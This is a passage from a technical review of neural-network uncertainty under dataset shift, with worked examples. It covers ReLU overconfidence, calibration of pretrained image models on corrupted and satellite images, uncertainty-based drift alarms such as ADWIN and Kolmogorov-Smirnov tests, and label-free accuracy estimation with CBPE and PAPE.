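Two checks support this explanation. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, and it did no better under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Methods that varied only the last layer did poorly, since versions of a network that share nearly all their layers also make most of the same mistakes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, these methods were worse than the ordinary network. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of the ensemble's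 gain came from the first five members.

### Confident errors far from the data

A single network can even grow more confident as an input becomes less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a very common type of classifier, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

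Consider a network that tells plums from apples by their diameter x in centimetres, using one such unit. Let the score for "apple" minus the score for "plum" be

g(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 4) − 4,

which makes the probability of "apple" 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The training data contain plums of about 4 cm and apples of about 8 cm.

| Object | Diameter | g | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea | 0.8 cm | −4 | Plum, 98% |
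| Plum | 4 cm | −4 | Plum, 98% |
| Large plum or small apple | 6 cm | 0 | 50% each |
| Apple | 8 cm | 4 | Apple, 98% |
| Melon | 20 cm | 28 | Apple, over 99.9999999% |

The network's confidence is lowest at 6 cm, halfway between the plums and apples it was trained on, and highest for a melon, which was not in its training data. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary between plums and apples, and a melon is very far from it. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve g to 14 and still leave the confidence above 99.999%. An ensemble would help only if some members extrapolated differently to larger fruit, because members that all learned to label larger fruit "apple" would agree on the melon.

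The general proof is similar. In a ReLU network of any size, each class score is made of a finite number of linear pieces. An input that keeps moving away from the origin in one direction eventually enters a piece that never ends. There, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score's lead keeps increasing and the probability of its class approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rates of change in that piece. The fruit network doesn't meet this condition below 4 cm, where both scores are constant, so its confidence in "plum" stays at 98%.

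The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on ordinary test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 82% on random noise. A random test picture had higher confidence than a random house number 85% of the time. But an average of 80% is still far too high for house numbers, because none of the network's ten classes is correct for them.

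They then trained the network to be unsure about noise, including noise that a search program had altered to produce high confidence. Average confidence dropped to 10% on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. It stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in other categories. Training a network to be unsure about one kind of unfamiliar input therefore may not make it unsure about others that look more like the familiar images.

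### Large pretrained image models

Networks in 2019 were mostly trained for one task on one dataset. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and adapt it to their task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about how far this solves the problem, partly because they test models on different images.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older models with three newer ones on ImageNet. The newer models were underconfident on clean images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. As corruption increased, the newer models' accuracy and ECE both fell.

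Calibration can improve in this way even when confidence falls much less than accuracy, because the model starts out underconfident. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 86% to 75% while its average confidence falls from 77% to 72%. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, so calibration improves, although confidence has fallen less than half as much as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues give this explanation, and their recalibration results support it. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but it also removed the initial underconfidence. The scaled version of EVA, another of the newer models, had a higher ECE than the original at the two highest levels of corruption, by 0.018 and 0.034.

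The advantage also disappeared on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted pretrained models to about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test pictures. Calibration error rose with classification error, as it had for older networks. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge numbers of images similar to those in the earlier tests.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied realistic shifts instead of artificial corruption. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue samples with a different stain. Models adapted from pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of just three models improved calibration further, and worked best when each member's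 temperature was set before averaging.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective repair for single models was adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, even the medical ones. However, the same step often made ensembles worse. Better calibration under shift also often meant worse calibration on familiar data, which would be a loss with no benefit for a hospital whose scanner never changes.

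Satellite images gave the worst results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, eight of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output, leaving the model itself unchanged, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clear images, the satellite and general-purpose models were equally accurate and equally well calibrated. At the middle level of cloud, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40 for the satellite models and 0.24 for the general-purpose ones.

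Temperature scaling on clear images made no useful difference. Ensembles helped a little at the middle level but did harm at the highest for one model. Their five members were simple classifiers on top of the same frozen network, so they had little scope to disagree, much like the last-layer methods of 2019. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

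Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence could be used to choose which cases to refer to people. They measured how much worse each model's risk-coverage curve was than that of a perfect ranking, in which every error has lower confidence than every correct prediction. A perfect ranking scores zero. The last column below gives the approximate score of a random ranking, calculated from the average accuracy.

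| Cloud | Accuracy | Excess area under the curve | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Middle level | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Highest level | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Confidence therefore ranked predictions well on clear images. Its ranking was about halfway between perfect and random at the middle level of cloud, and not much better than random at the highest. As cloud increased, withholding the least confident tenth of the predictions eventually stopped improving accuracy. This is partly because, at 15% accuracy, withholding a tenth would raise accuracy only to about 17% even with a perfect ranking.

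An alarm based on average confidence could detect such a shift given enough images, although Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a model's own confidence cannot reveal it. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so their figures imply that average confidence was at least 80% on clear images and at most 71% at the middle level of cloud. Confidence therefore fell by at least nine percentage points, while accuracy fell by fifty. A user who took the remaining confidence as the model's accuracy would be badly misled.

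The satellite models' internal representations of an image changed less under corruption than those of the general-purpose models, even though they lost as much useful information. If a cloudy image produces nearly the same representation as a clear one, the classifier that uses it will tend to be about as confident. This differs from the melon example, where an extreme input produces an extreme score. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and there is an exception: the representations of one satellite model, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training methods may also contribute, since general-purpose models are often pretrained on blurred and recoloured images, while satellite models are mostly pretrained on cropped and masked ones.

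Having similar images in pretraining therefore doesn't fully explain which models do well. Better calibration methods may narrow the gap. *TrustMix* (2026) had the lowest or joint lowest ECE on heavily corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images, although it used only clean data for calibration. Its advantage was less consistent on a measure that scores the full set of probabilities.

### Language models

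Confidence is harder to define for a language model, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One measure uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. This measure mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. The model divides probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", for example, even though they give the same answer.

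Another measure has the model answer the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers mean the same thing. This allows for differences in wording, but unlike an ensemble's predictions, all ten answers come from one set of parameters. Their agreement shows only how strongly that model favours an answer, so a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it all ten times.

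Neither measure, therefore, has to fall on unfamiliar subjects, and results for image classifiers cannot settle whether it does. The 2019 text experiment is little help either, because its network only sorted posts by topic. For models that relate pictures to text, the choice of measure matters more under shift. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) scored several measures by rank correlation on sketches and other unusual pictures. One simple measure had a perfect score in most tests, while another averaged close to zero and varied widely.

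### Photon counts and Android malware

Outside image recognition, an ensemble gave a clearer signal in a physics problem. Anteneh (2026), in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, trained ten networks to estimate how far a laser's frequency is from that of a simulated atom. The inputs were the 48 time delays between successive photons from the atom. Each network m outputs an estimate μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the total variance of the ensemble is

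σ² = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m.

The first term represents noise and the second represents disagreement among the networks, like the two parts of an ensemble's entropy. If half the networks estimate 1.0 and half estimate 1.2, each with a variance of 0.04, the noise term is 0.04 and the disagreement term is 0.01.

Anteneh then changed how strongly the laser drove the atom, although the networks had been trained at only one setting. Uncertainty almost always rose as the setting moved further from the original, and disagreement between the networks was the part most likely to grow. Random errors in the photon timings also raised the uncertainty, so it could be used to detect a faulty detector. On familiar data, the uncertainty was well calibrated for most values, but the experiment did not test whether it grew in step with the error when the data shifted.

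Android malware is a harder test because real attackers and software developers cause the changes. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They labelled an app harmless if no antivirus scanner flagged it and malicious if at least four did. Some labels later changed, probably because the scanners had changed their verdicts.

For each year, they trained a classifier on 70% of the apps with stable labels. They then compared its entropy on the remaining stable apps with its entropy on the relabelled ones. The gap was widest in 2016:

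| Information about the app | Entropy, stable label | Entropy, revised label |
|---|---|---|
| Code and permissions | 0.340 | 0.479 |
| Structure of function calls | 0.341 | 0.488 |
| Behaviour when run | 0.555 | 0.669 |

A security team could use such a difference to choose which apps an analyst should re-examine. The difference became less dependable in later years and had nearly vanished by 2023 to 2025, but the estimates for those years are unstable because they had few relabelled apps.

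High entropy on relabelled apps is also weaker evidence about drift than it may seem. An app whose scanner verdicts change is probably a borderline case, and a classifier can have high entropy on borderline cases even when nothing has changed. Kamol and colleagues trained a new classifier for each year, so the entropy figures do not track a single model over time.

Their other experiments measured that ageing with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. One detector based on code and permissions scored 92 out of 100 on apps from the same period as its training data, 40 on somewhat later apps, and 36 on much later ones. A drift alarm would have to detect that decline from the outputs of a single, unchanged classifier.

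## Data streams: using uncertainty as a drift alarm

A data stream is a series of cases that reach a model one after another, such as new apps in a store or sensor readings in a factory. A drift detector raises an alarm when some measure changes by more than its ordinary fluctuation. Many detectors track the model's error rate, which requires a label for every case soon after the prediction. In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) tracked the model's uncertainty instead.

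One example is a production line where people used to inspect every finished part. A model trained on sensor data and the inspectors' past verdicts replaces them, so no new labels come in. Meanwhile, machines wear out and raw materials change. The factory can still ask an inspector to label some parts, but it needs to know when to ask.

### Uncertainty Drift Detection

The method, called Uncertainty Drift Detection, handles each new case in four steps.

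1. Run Monte Carlo dropout with 50 or 100 passes, and use the average output as the prediction.
2. Calculate the uncertainty. For a category, this is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. For a quantity, it is the variance of the outputs.
3. Give this number to ADWIN, a program that looks for changes in the average of a series.
4. If ADWIN signals a change, obtain labels for the most recent cases, equal in number to 1% of the whole stream. Retrain the network on these cases and the original training data.

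Detecting drift therefore doesn't require labels, but responding to it does, and some labels take longer to get than others. An inspector can label yesterday's parts today, but a bank has to wait to learn whether last month's borrowers will repay.

### How ADWIN finds a change

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values. As new values arrive, it splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part and compares their means. If the means differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change and discards the older part. The window grows while the series is stable.

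Suppose the window holds eight uncertainties: 0.20, 0.18, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.41. Splitting after the third value gives means of 0.20 and 0.32, a difference of 0.12. Splitting after the fifth gives means of 0.20 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20, which is the largest for any split. With a fixed threshold of 0.18, ADWIN would cut after the fifth value and keep only the last three.

In practice the threshold depends on how many values each part holds, because short series fluctuate more. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version is

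ε = √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ),

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002, the threshold for five old and three new values is 1.6, which no difference can reach. For 500 old and 300 new values with the same means of 0.20 and 0.40, it is 0.195, and ADWIN cuts.

Small changes take much longer to detect. After 10,000 stable values, this rule needs about 215 new ones to detect a rise of 0.20 and about 920 to detect a rise of 0.10. Raising δ from 0.002 to 0.1 only reduces the 215 to about 165. Common software uses a tighter threshold that accounts for the values' variance, so it usually signals sooner.

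Baier and colleagues adjusted ADWIN's sensitivity for each stream. They trained the network on the first 5% of the data and chose a setting that made ADWIN signal once in the next 10%. If ADWIN detected no change there, they used the default of 0.002. This tuning needs no labels, but it assumes that a signal in that stretch marks a change worth detecting.

### Tests on twelve streams

Baier and colleagues tested their method on two artificial streams, where they knew when each change happened and whether it affected the relation between inputs and outcomes. They compared it with KSWIN, which tests each input separately for a change in its distribution.

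| Stream | Alarm | Average delay | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Uncertainty | 133 cases | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | Inputs (KSWIN) | 66 cases | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | Uncertainty | 247 cases | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Inputs (KSWIN) | 50 cases | 11 | 0 |

The uncertainty alarm did not respond to the harmless changes, as expected from the argument for selectivity. In the Friedman stream, for instance, half of the ten inputs have no effect on the outcome, so changes to them are harmless. But the harmful changes were also made by altering inputs, so the test does not cover cases where the outcomes change but the inputs do not. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such changes, which they assume are rare in practice.

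The other ten streams come from real measurements, including the Washington bicycle rentals. In four of them, which record flying insects, the researchers created drift by changing the temperature. The exact times of the harmful changes are mostly unknown, so the comparison uses prediction quality after retraining. When the model predicts categories, the measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

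The table shows five of the eight classification streams and the average for all eight. Evenly spaced retraining and the input alarm were held to the same number of retrainings as the uncertainty alarm. The error alarm, which applied ADWIN to the true errors, used every label and had no limit on the number of retrainings.

| Stream | No retraining | Evenly spaced | Input alarm | Uncertainty alarm | Error alarm | Retrainings (uncertainty / error) |
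|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, sudden changes | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.497 | 9 / 9 |
| Network attacks | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.964 | 0.984 | 20 / 61 |
| Gas sensors | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.484 | 0.480 | 39 / 49 |
| Electricity prices | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.471 | 13 / 45 |
| Webcam in Venice | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 14 / 116 |
| Average of eight | 0.313 | 0.454 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.505 | 16 / 40 |

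The uncertainty alarm performed nearly as well as the error alarm with far fewer labels. Since each retraining uses labels for 1% of the stream, the uncertainty alarm needed labels for at most 4% to 39% of the cases, beyond the initial training data. At the upper end, a factory would still have to inspect about two parts in five.

Much of the improvement came from the retraining itself rather than its timing. On average, evenly spaced retraining achieved more than three quarters of the uncertainty alarm's gain. It also beat the input alarm, perhaps because limiting that alarm kept only its most significant signals, which may have been bunched together.

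For bicycle rentals, retraining the model the five times the uncertainty alarm went off cut the typical error from 171 to 130 bikes an hour, compared with 145 for evenly spaced retraining. On the air-quality stream, the uncertainty alarm reduced the error by less than 2%, and every other strategy, including the error alarm, did worse than never retraining. Retraining on recent data can evidently make a model worse, for example if the data come from a season that is about to end.

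### Whether better calibration gives better alarms

*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) kept ADWIN and varied the source of the uncertainty. It compared a baseline, the entropy of one ordinary network's output, with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, and two newer methods, SWAG and ASH. SWAG fits a bell curve to the values a network's parameters take during training, then draws 100 networks from it. ASH sets the weakest 60% of the signals in one late layer to zero.

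The averages below cover seven of the classification streams that the 2021 study also used.

| Source of uncertainty | Correlation without retraining | Correlation with alarm | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.284 | 0.423 | 6,821 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.286 | 0.422 | 7,339 s |
| Ensemble | 0.279 | 0.417 | 15,653 s |
| SWAG | 0.293 | 0.426 | 9,036 s |
| ASH | 0.283 | 0.421 | 6,890 s |

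SWAG was much better calibrated than the others on six of the seven streams, but this made almost no difference to the result, probably because ADWIN responds to changes in the average uncertainty, not its level. The ensemble, which held up best on corrupted photographs, had no advantage here and took more than twice as long as the single network.

Winter and colleagues also tested whether the SWAG alarm triggered retraining at good times. Retraining equally often but at even intervals gave an average correlation of 0.411, and retraining at random times gave 0.404. Retraining without the alarm therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the alarm's improvement over no retraining. The alarm was clearly better for gas sensors (0.460 against 0.387) and electricity prices (0.419 against 0.346), while even spacing was clearly better on two insect streams in which the temperature rose gradually over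 several cycles. A company that can retrain every month should therefore compare any alarm with that schedule before relying on the alarm.

### An earlier alarm that needs labels

A model's predictions can become less certain while its error rate stays the same. Suppose a classifier usually gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, but only 0.60 after the data changes. Its predictions are still right, so the error rate has not changed, but a slightly larger change in the data would make many of them wrong. Lu, Lu and colleagues built a detector that uses this rise in uncertainty to detect drift (*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, 2024, presented at AAAI 2025).

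Their index is one minus the probability the model gave to the true class, so it requires labels, and the method does not help during the blind period. "Early" means before the error rate rises. The detector tries splitting the recent stream at each boundary between batches. For each split, it sorts the correct predictions on both sides into bins by their index and puts all the wrong predictions in one further bin. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sides fill the bins in different proportions. If the smallest p-value is below a threshold, the detector signals drift, discards the older data and retrains the model.

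Lu and colleagues prove that if the histograms on both sides are identical, the error rates must be equal too, because errors have their own bin. They conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate, but this is true only of the information it contains. With a limited number of cases, the extra bins make it harder to detect a change in the error rate alone. Such a change gives the same chi-squared statistic with two bins or six, but to show a difference at the 5% level, the statistic must exceed 3.84 with two bins and 11.07 with six.

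Some version of the detector had the highest accuracy in a comparison with seven older detectors in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier when models kept learning, and in 15 when models trained only at the start and after alarms. It also beat five recent methods on seven of eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the five of those seven in the paper's main table. On flight delays, it lost by more than five points to a method that adjusts an ensemble instead of discarding old data.

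The ranking includes three versions of the detector, with different thresholds, but only one version of each rival, which gives the detector some advantage. The main results also measure accuracy after retraining, so they do not show how many cases earlier the detector found a change than its rivals did. Lu and colleagues also do not correct for testing many dividing points, each of which adds another chance of a false alarm.

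### Comparing a new batch with a reference set

Many companies score cases in batches, daily or monthly. Two open software packages, Alibi Detect and DataEval, offer a simple drift alarm for these batches. According to Seldon's Alibi Detect documentation, *Model Uncertainty*, the user first sets aside reference cases on which the model works well. These should not include the training data, because a model tends to be more confident on it. The software calculates the model's uncertainty for every case in the reference set and the new batch, then compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

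For each possible uncertainty value, the test compares the share of each set that lies at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of the reference cases but 65% of the new ones have an entropy of 0.3 or less, and no other value gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. By default, DataEval signals drift when the p-value is below 0.05.

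Alibi Detect can also count only the cases near the decision boundary, for example those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes a similar method, which raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitored the inputs.

A significant difference can be too small to matter. The smallest gap that counts as significant shrinks as the sets grow:

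| Cases in each set | Smallest significant gap at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 points |

With a million cases in each set, the alarm would sound if 80.0% of the old cases and 79.8% of the new ones had low entropy. Real populations almost always differ by that much from one month to the next. With a hundred cases in each set, the test would usually miss a shift of ten points. The p-value depends on both the size of the change and the amount of data, but only the size of the change matters to the model's owner.

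Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) that false positives in very large datasets are extremely challenging to control when labels arrive late. Repeated testing adds to the problem, because a weekly test at the 5% level will produce an average of two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

The owner can set a better threshold from the gap itself, which both packages can report. This means calculating the gap for past months in which the model's accuracy did not drop, then setting the alarm above the largest one. Using batches of the same size each time keeps the comparison fair.

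DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection* recommends the test for concept drift, but with a fixed model the test can detect concept drift only if the inputs also change. It also warns that the test may miss drift when the model is confident and wrong, as it often was on the cloudy satellite pictures.

### Tracing an alarm to inputs or cases

An alarm is more useful if it helps identify its cause. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, look for the inputs responsible. They measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which creates new training sets by drawing cases at random with replacement from the original, so some appear several times and about 37% are left out. A model trained on each set makes a prediction. The spread of these predictions, together with the errors on the left-out cases, gives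 a prediction interval. Only the spread varies from case to case, so a wider interval means the retrained models disagree more.

To find the cause of a rise in uncertainty, they train a second model to predict the uncertainty from the inputs, then use Shapley values to divide its output among those inputs. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Suppose the predicted uncertainty of a house price is 10 for a typical house, 16 if only the living area is unusual, 12 if only the basement is, and 22 if both are. Living area adds 6 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so its value is 8. The basement adds 2 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full rise of 12, from 10 to 22.

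Mougan and Nielsen applied this to a network that predicts house prices from living area, basement area and a column of random numbers. They shifted all three inputs by five standard deviations. The population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to the inputs, flagged all three. The Shapley values, which explain the rise in uncertainty, were large for the two areas and small for the random numbers. An engineer would want this selectivity, but the shift was extreme, and nobody knows what houses that large would have sold for. The inputs that raise uncertainty may also differ from those that cause errors.

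They also tested how closely the interval width followed the model's error on eight datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input, trained models on the middle third and made predictions for the whole dataset. For five of six model types, the width followed the error more closely than statistical tests on the inputs did, often by a small margin. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was clearly better, with an average discrepancy of 0.50 against 0.74 for the interval width.

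In a stream of images, each input is a single pixel and means little on its own. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, look for the affected images instead. They train a classifier to tell whether an image comes from before or after a suspected change. An image that could plausibly come from either period shows no sign of drift, but if the classifier can rule out one period, the image belongs to a kind that has become more or less common.

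Conformal prediction determines when the classifier can rule out a period. Suppose the calibration set has 99 images from the earlier period, and only one of them looks at least as unlike that period as the new image does. The p-value for "earlier" is then (1 + 1) / (1 + 99), or 0.02, so the method rules out the earlier period at the 5% level. The procedure repeats this calculation with many random divisions into training and calibration images and takes the median of the smallest p-values.

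In the hardest test, which used 250 images from each period, the only change was the direction a fish faced. With decision trees and thousands of repetitions, a random affected image ranked above a random unaffected one about 90% of the time. With fewer images, no method did better than chance. The classifier is separate from the deployed model, so the method finds changed images whether or not the change harms the deployed model's performance. A fish recognizer may work equally well whichever way the fish faces. The owner can check by labelling a few of the images the method picks out.

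### When uncertainty falls

Drift can also lower a model's uncertainty. The fruit classifier that was almost certain a melon was an apple would become more confident if melons replaced the apples on its conveyor belt, and an alarm that reacts only to rising uncertainty would miss the change. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) describes Uncertainty Drift Detection as signalling when uncertainty significantly increases or decreases, and ADWIN's rule does compare means in both directions.

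A fall in uncertainty can also be a good sign. If an app store receives fewer borderline apps, its malware detector will rightly become more certain. Retraining can also lower uncertainty, and since the window may still hold values from the old model, ADWIN could flag the improvement as another change. Emptying the window after each retraining avoids this. Since the direction alone doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, a fall is a reason to label a few cases before spending money on retraining.

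Opposite changes can also cancel out. If half the cases become more uncertain and the other half less so by the same amount, the mean does not change and ADWIN detects no drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can still detect this because it compares whole distributions.

### False alarms or late detection

A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. On the Mixed stream, the input alarm detected changes about 197 cases earlier than the uncertainty alarm. If a change raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, the earlier detection would prevent about 39 errors per change. That might justify the 11 false alarms if each error could injure someone, but probably not if an error only sent a good part back for inspection.

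Other comparisons suggest that zero false alarms on two artificial streams is an unusually good result. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) tested several detectors and found that those that monitored errors gave false alarms when a change was very gradual, and those that monitored the data gave false alarms when the inputs were categorical.

Researchers also tend to tune detectors on the same streams they test them on, or on similar ones. Winter and colleagues, for instance, used sensitivity settings from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.1, depending on the stream, but a user with a new stream wouldn't know which setting to choose. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) proposes a stricter test that adds changes at known times to seven real streams and tunes each detector on all the streams except the one used to score it.

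Where labels are available on request, checking a small sample before retraining can make a sensitive alarm practical. Suppose the factory's model is normally right 90% of the time. After each alarm, an inspector checks 100 recent parts at random, and the factory retrains the model only if at least 16 predictions were wrong. The factory would then retrain after about 4% of alarms if accuracy is still 90%, and after about 87% if it has dropped to 80%. For a stream of 100,000 parts, each false alarm would usually require 100 labels instead of the 1,000 that Uncertainty Drift Detection would request.

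## Census data: estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm signals that something has changed, but not how many more parts the factory's model now misjudges. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) try to work out that number in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), estimates a model's current accuracy from its probabilities. They tested it on US census data, where the true answers are available, so they could check every estimate.

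Three of the four authors work for NannyML, a Belgian company that sells monitoring software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The data-quality company Soda bought NannyML in June 2025, as Elakhrass and Masschelein announced in *A New Chapter for Data Quality Starts Now*.

### Counting expected errors

PAPE extends an earlier method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which is part of NannyML's free software library. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of five people has a job, and predicts "employed" when the probability is at least 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, a person at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being employed, so the prediction "employed" has a 90% chance of being right. A person at 0.3 gets the prediction "not employed", which has a 70% chance of being right.

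| Probability of a job | Prediction | Chance that it is right | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Employed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | Employed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Employed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | Not employed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Not employed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The expected accuracy is 3.9 / 5, or 0.78. The first three rows also give 2.4 expected true positives (people correctly predicted to have a job) and 0.6 false positives. The last two give 0.5 expected false negatives (employed people the model misses) and 1.5 true negatives. Other measures follow from these four counts. For example, the F1 score, which the malware study used, is

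F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN) = 4.8 / 5.9 ≈ 0.81.

This ratio of expected counts only approximates the expected F1 score, but the approximation improves quickly with more cases. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) used the same sums to estimate a classifier's F1 score without knowing the sources' true classes.

For accuracy alone, CBPE gives the same answer as average confidence, a much older method that averages the probability of the predicted class over all cases. The other measures matter when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts "no default" for everyone is 95% accurate but has an F1 score of zero for defaults.

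### Why calibration makes the estimate right on average

Let q(s) be the share of predictions that have confidence s. If the model is calibrated, a share s of those predictions is right. Adding up over all confidence levels gives

accuracy = Σ q(s) · s,

and the right-hand side is the average confidence. For example, if half of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 90% and half have 60%, then 450 + 300 = 750 should be right, and the average confidence is also 75%. If hard cases become more common, so that only 200 predictions have 90% confidence and 800 have 60%, both figures fall to 66%. The estimate follows the decline without any labels, provided that predictions at 90% are still right 90% of the time.

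The accuracy of a single batch will vary around the estimate. In the example of five people, there is a 28% chance that all the predictions are right. With 500 predictions in the same proportions, the accuracy should fall between about 74% and 82% in 95% of batches, if the errors are independent. In *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) calculate such ranges from the exact distribution of the number of correct predictions. In their simulations, the ranges contained the true accuracy about as often as they should, but the ranges in NannyML's software at the time were far too wide.

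No real model is perfectly calibrated, but Białek and colleagues prove that the expected error of the accuracy estimate is at most the calibration error on the new data. The estimate's error can be smaller because overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another. The proof does not cover F1, which is not an average of scores for individual cases.

### How covariate shift breaks calibration

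The proof requires the model to be calibrated on the new data, and good calibration on the old data doesn't guarantee this, as the corrupted photographs showed. Calibration can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, because a model may give the same score to different kinds of people.

Suppose a model gives 200 people in the labelled data a 0.8 probability of having a job. Of the 100 who live in cities, 90 are employed, and of the 100 who live in the countryside, 70 are. The score is calibrated, since 160 of the 200 have jobs. In the new data, 80% of the people with this score live in the countryside. City and country people are as likely to have jobs as before, but the employed share of the whole group is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 74%, while average confidence would still use 80%.

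A model that had learned the correct probability for every input would avoid this problem, since it would give city people 0.9 and country people 0.7. Changing the mix of the two groups would change how often each score occurs, but the scores would stay accurate. Calibration is therefore most fragile where the model is too simple or lacks the data to tell groups apart.

### How PAPE repairs it

PAPE needs a batch of new, unlabelled cases and a labelled reference set that the monitored model was not trained on. PAPE has four steps.

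1. Mix the reference cases with the new ones and train a second model to estimate the probability h(x) that a case with inputs x is new.
2. Give each reference case the weight w(x) = (n_ref / n_new) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where n_ref and n_new are the numbers of reference and new cases. The weight estimates how many times more common such a case is in the new data.
3. Train a third model to predict the true outcome from the monitored model's score, using the reference labels and these weights.
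4. Replace the scores in the new batch with the third model's output, and calculate the expected counts as in CBPE.

In the example, suppose the new batch also holds 200 people with a score of 0.8, of whom 160 live in the countryside and 40 in cities. Among country people, 160 of 260 are new, so h is about 0.62 and the weight is 160 / 100 = 1.6. For city people the weight is 40 / 100 = 0.4. The weighted share of employed people in the reference set is

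(0.4 × 90 + 1.6 × 70) / (0.4 × 100 + 1.6 × 100) = 148 / 200 = 0.74,

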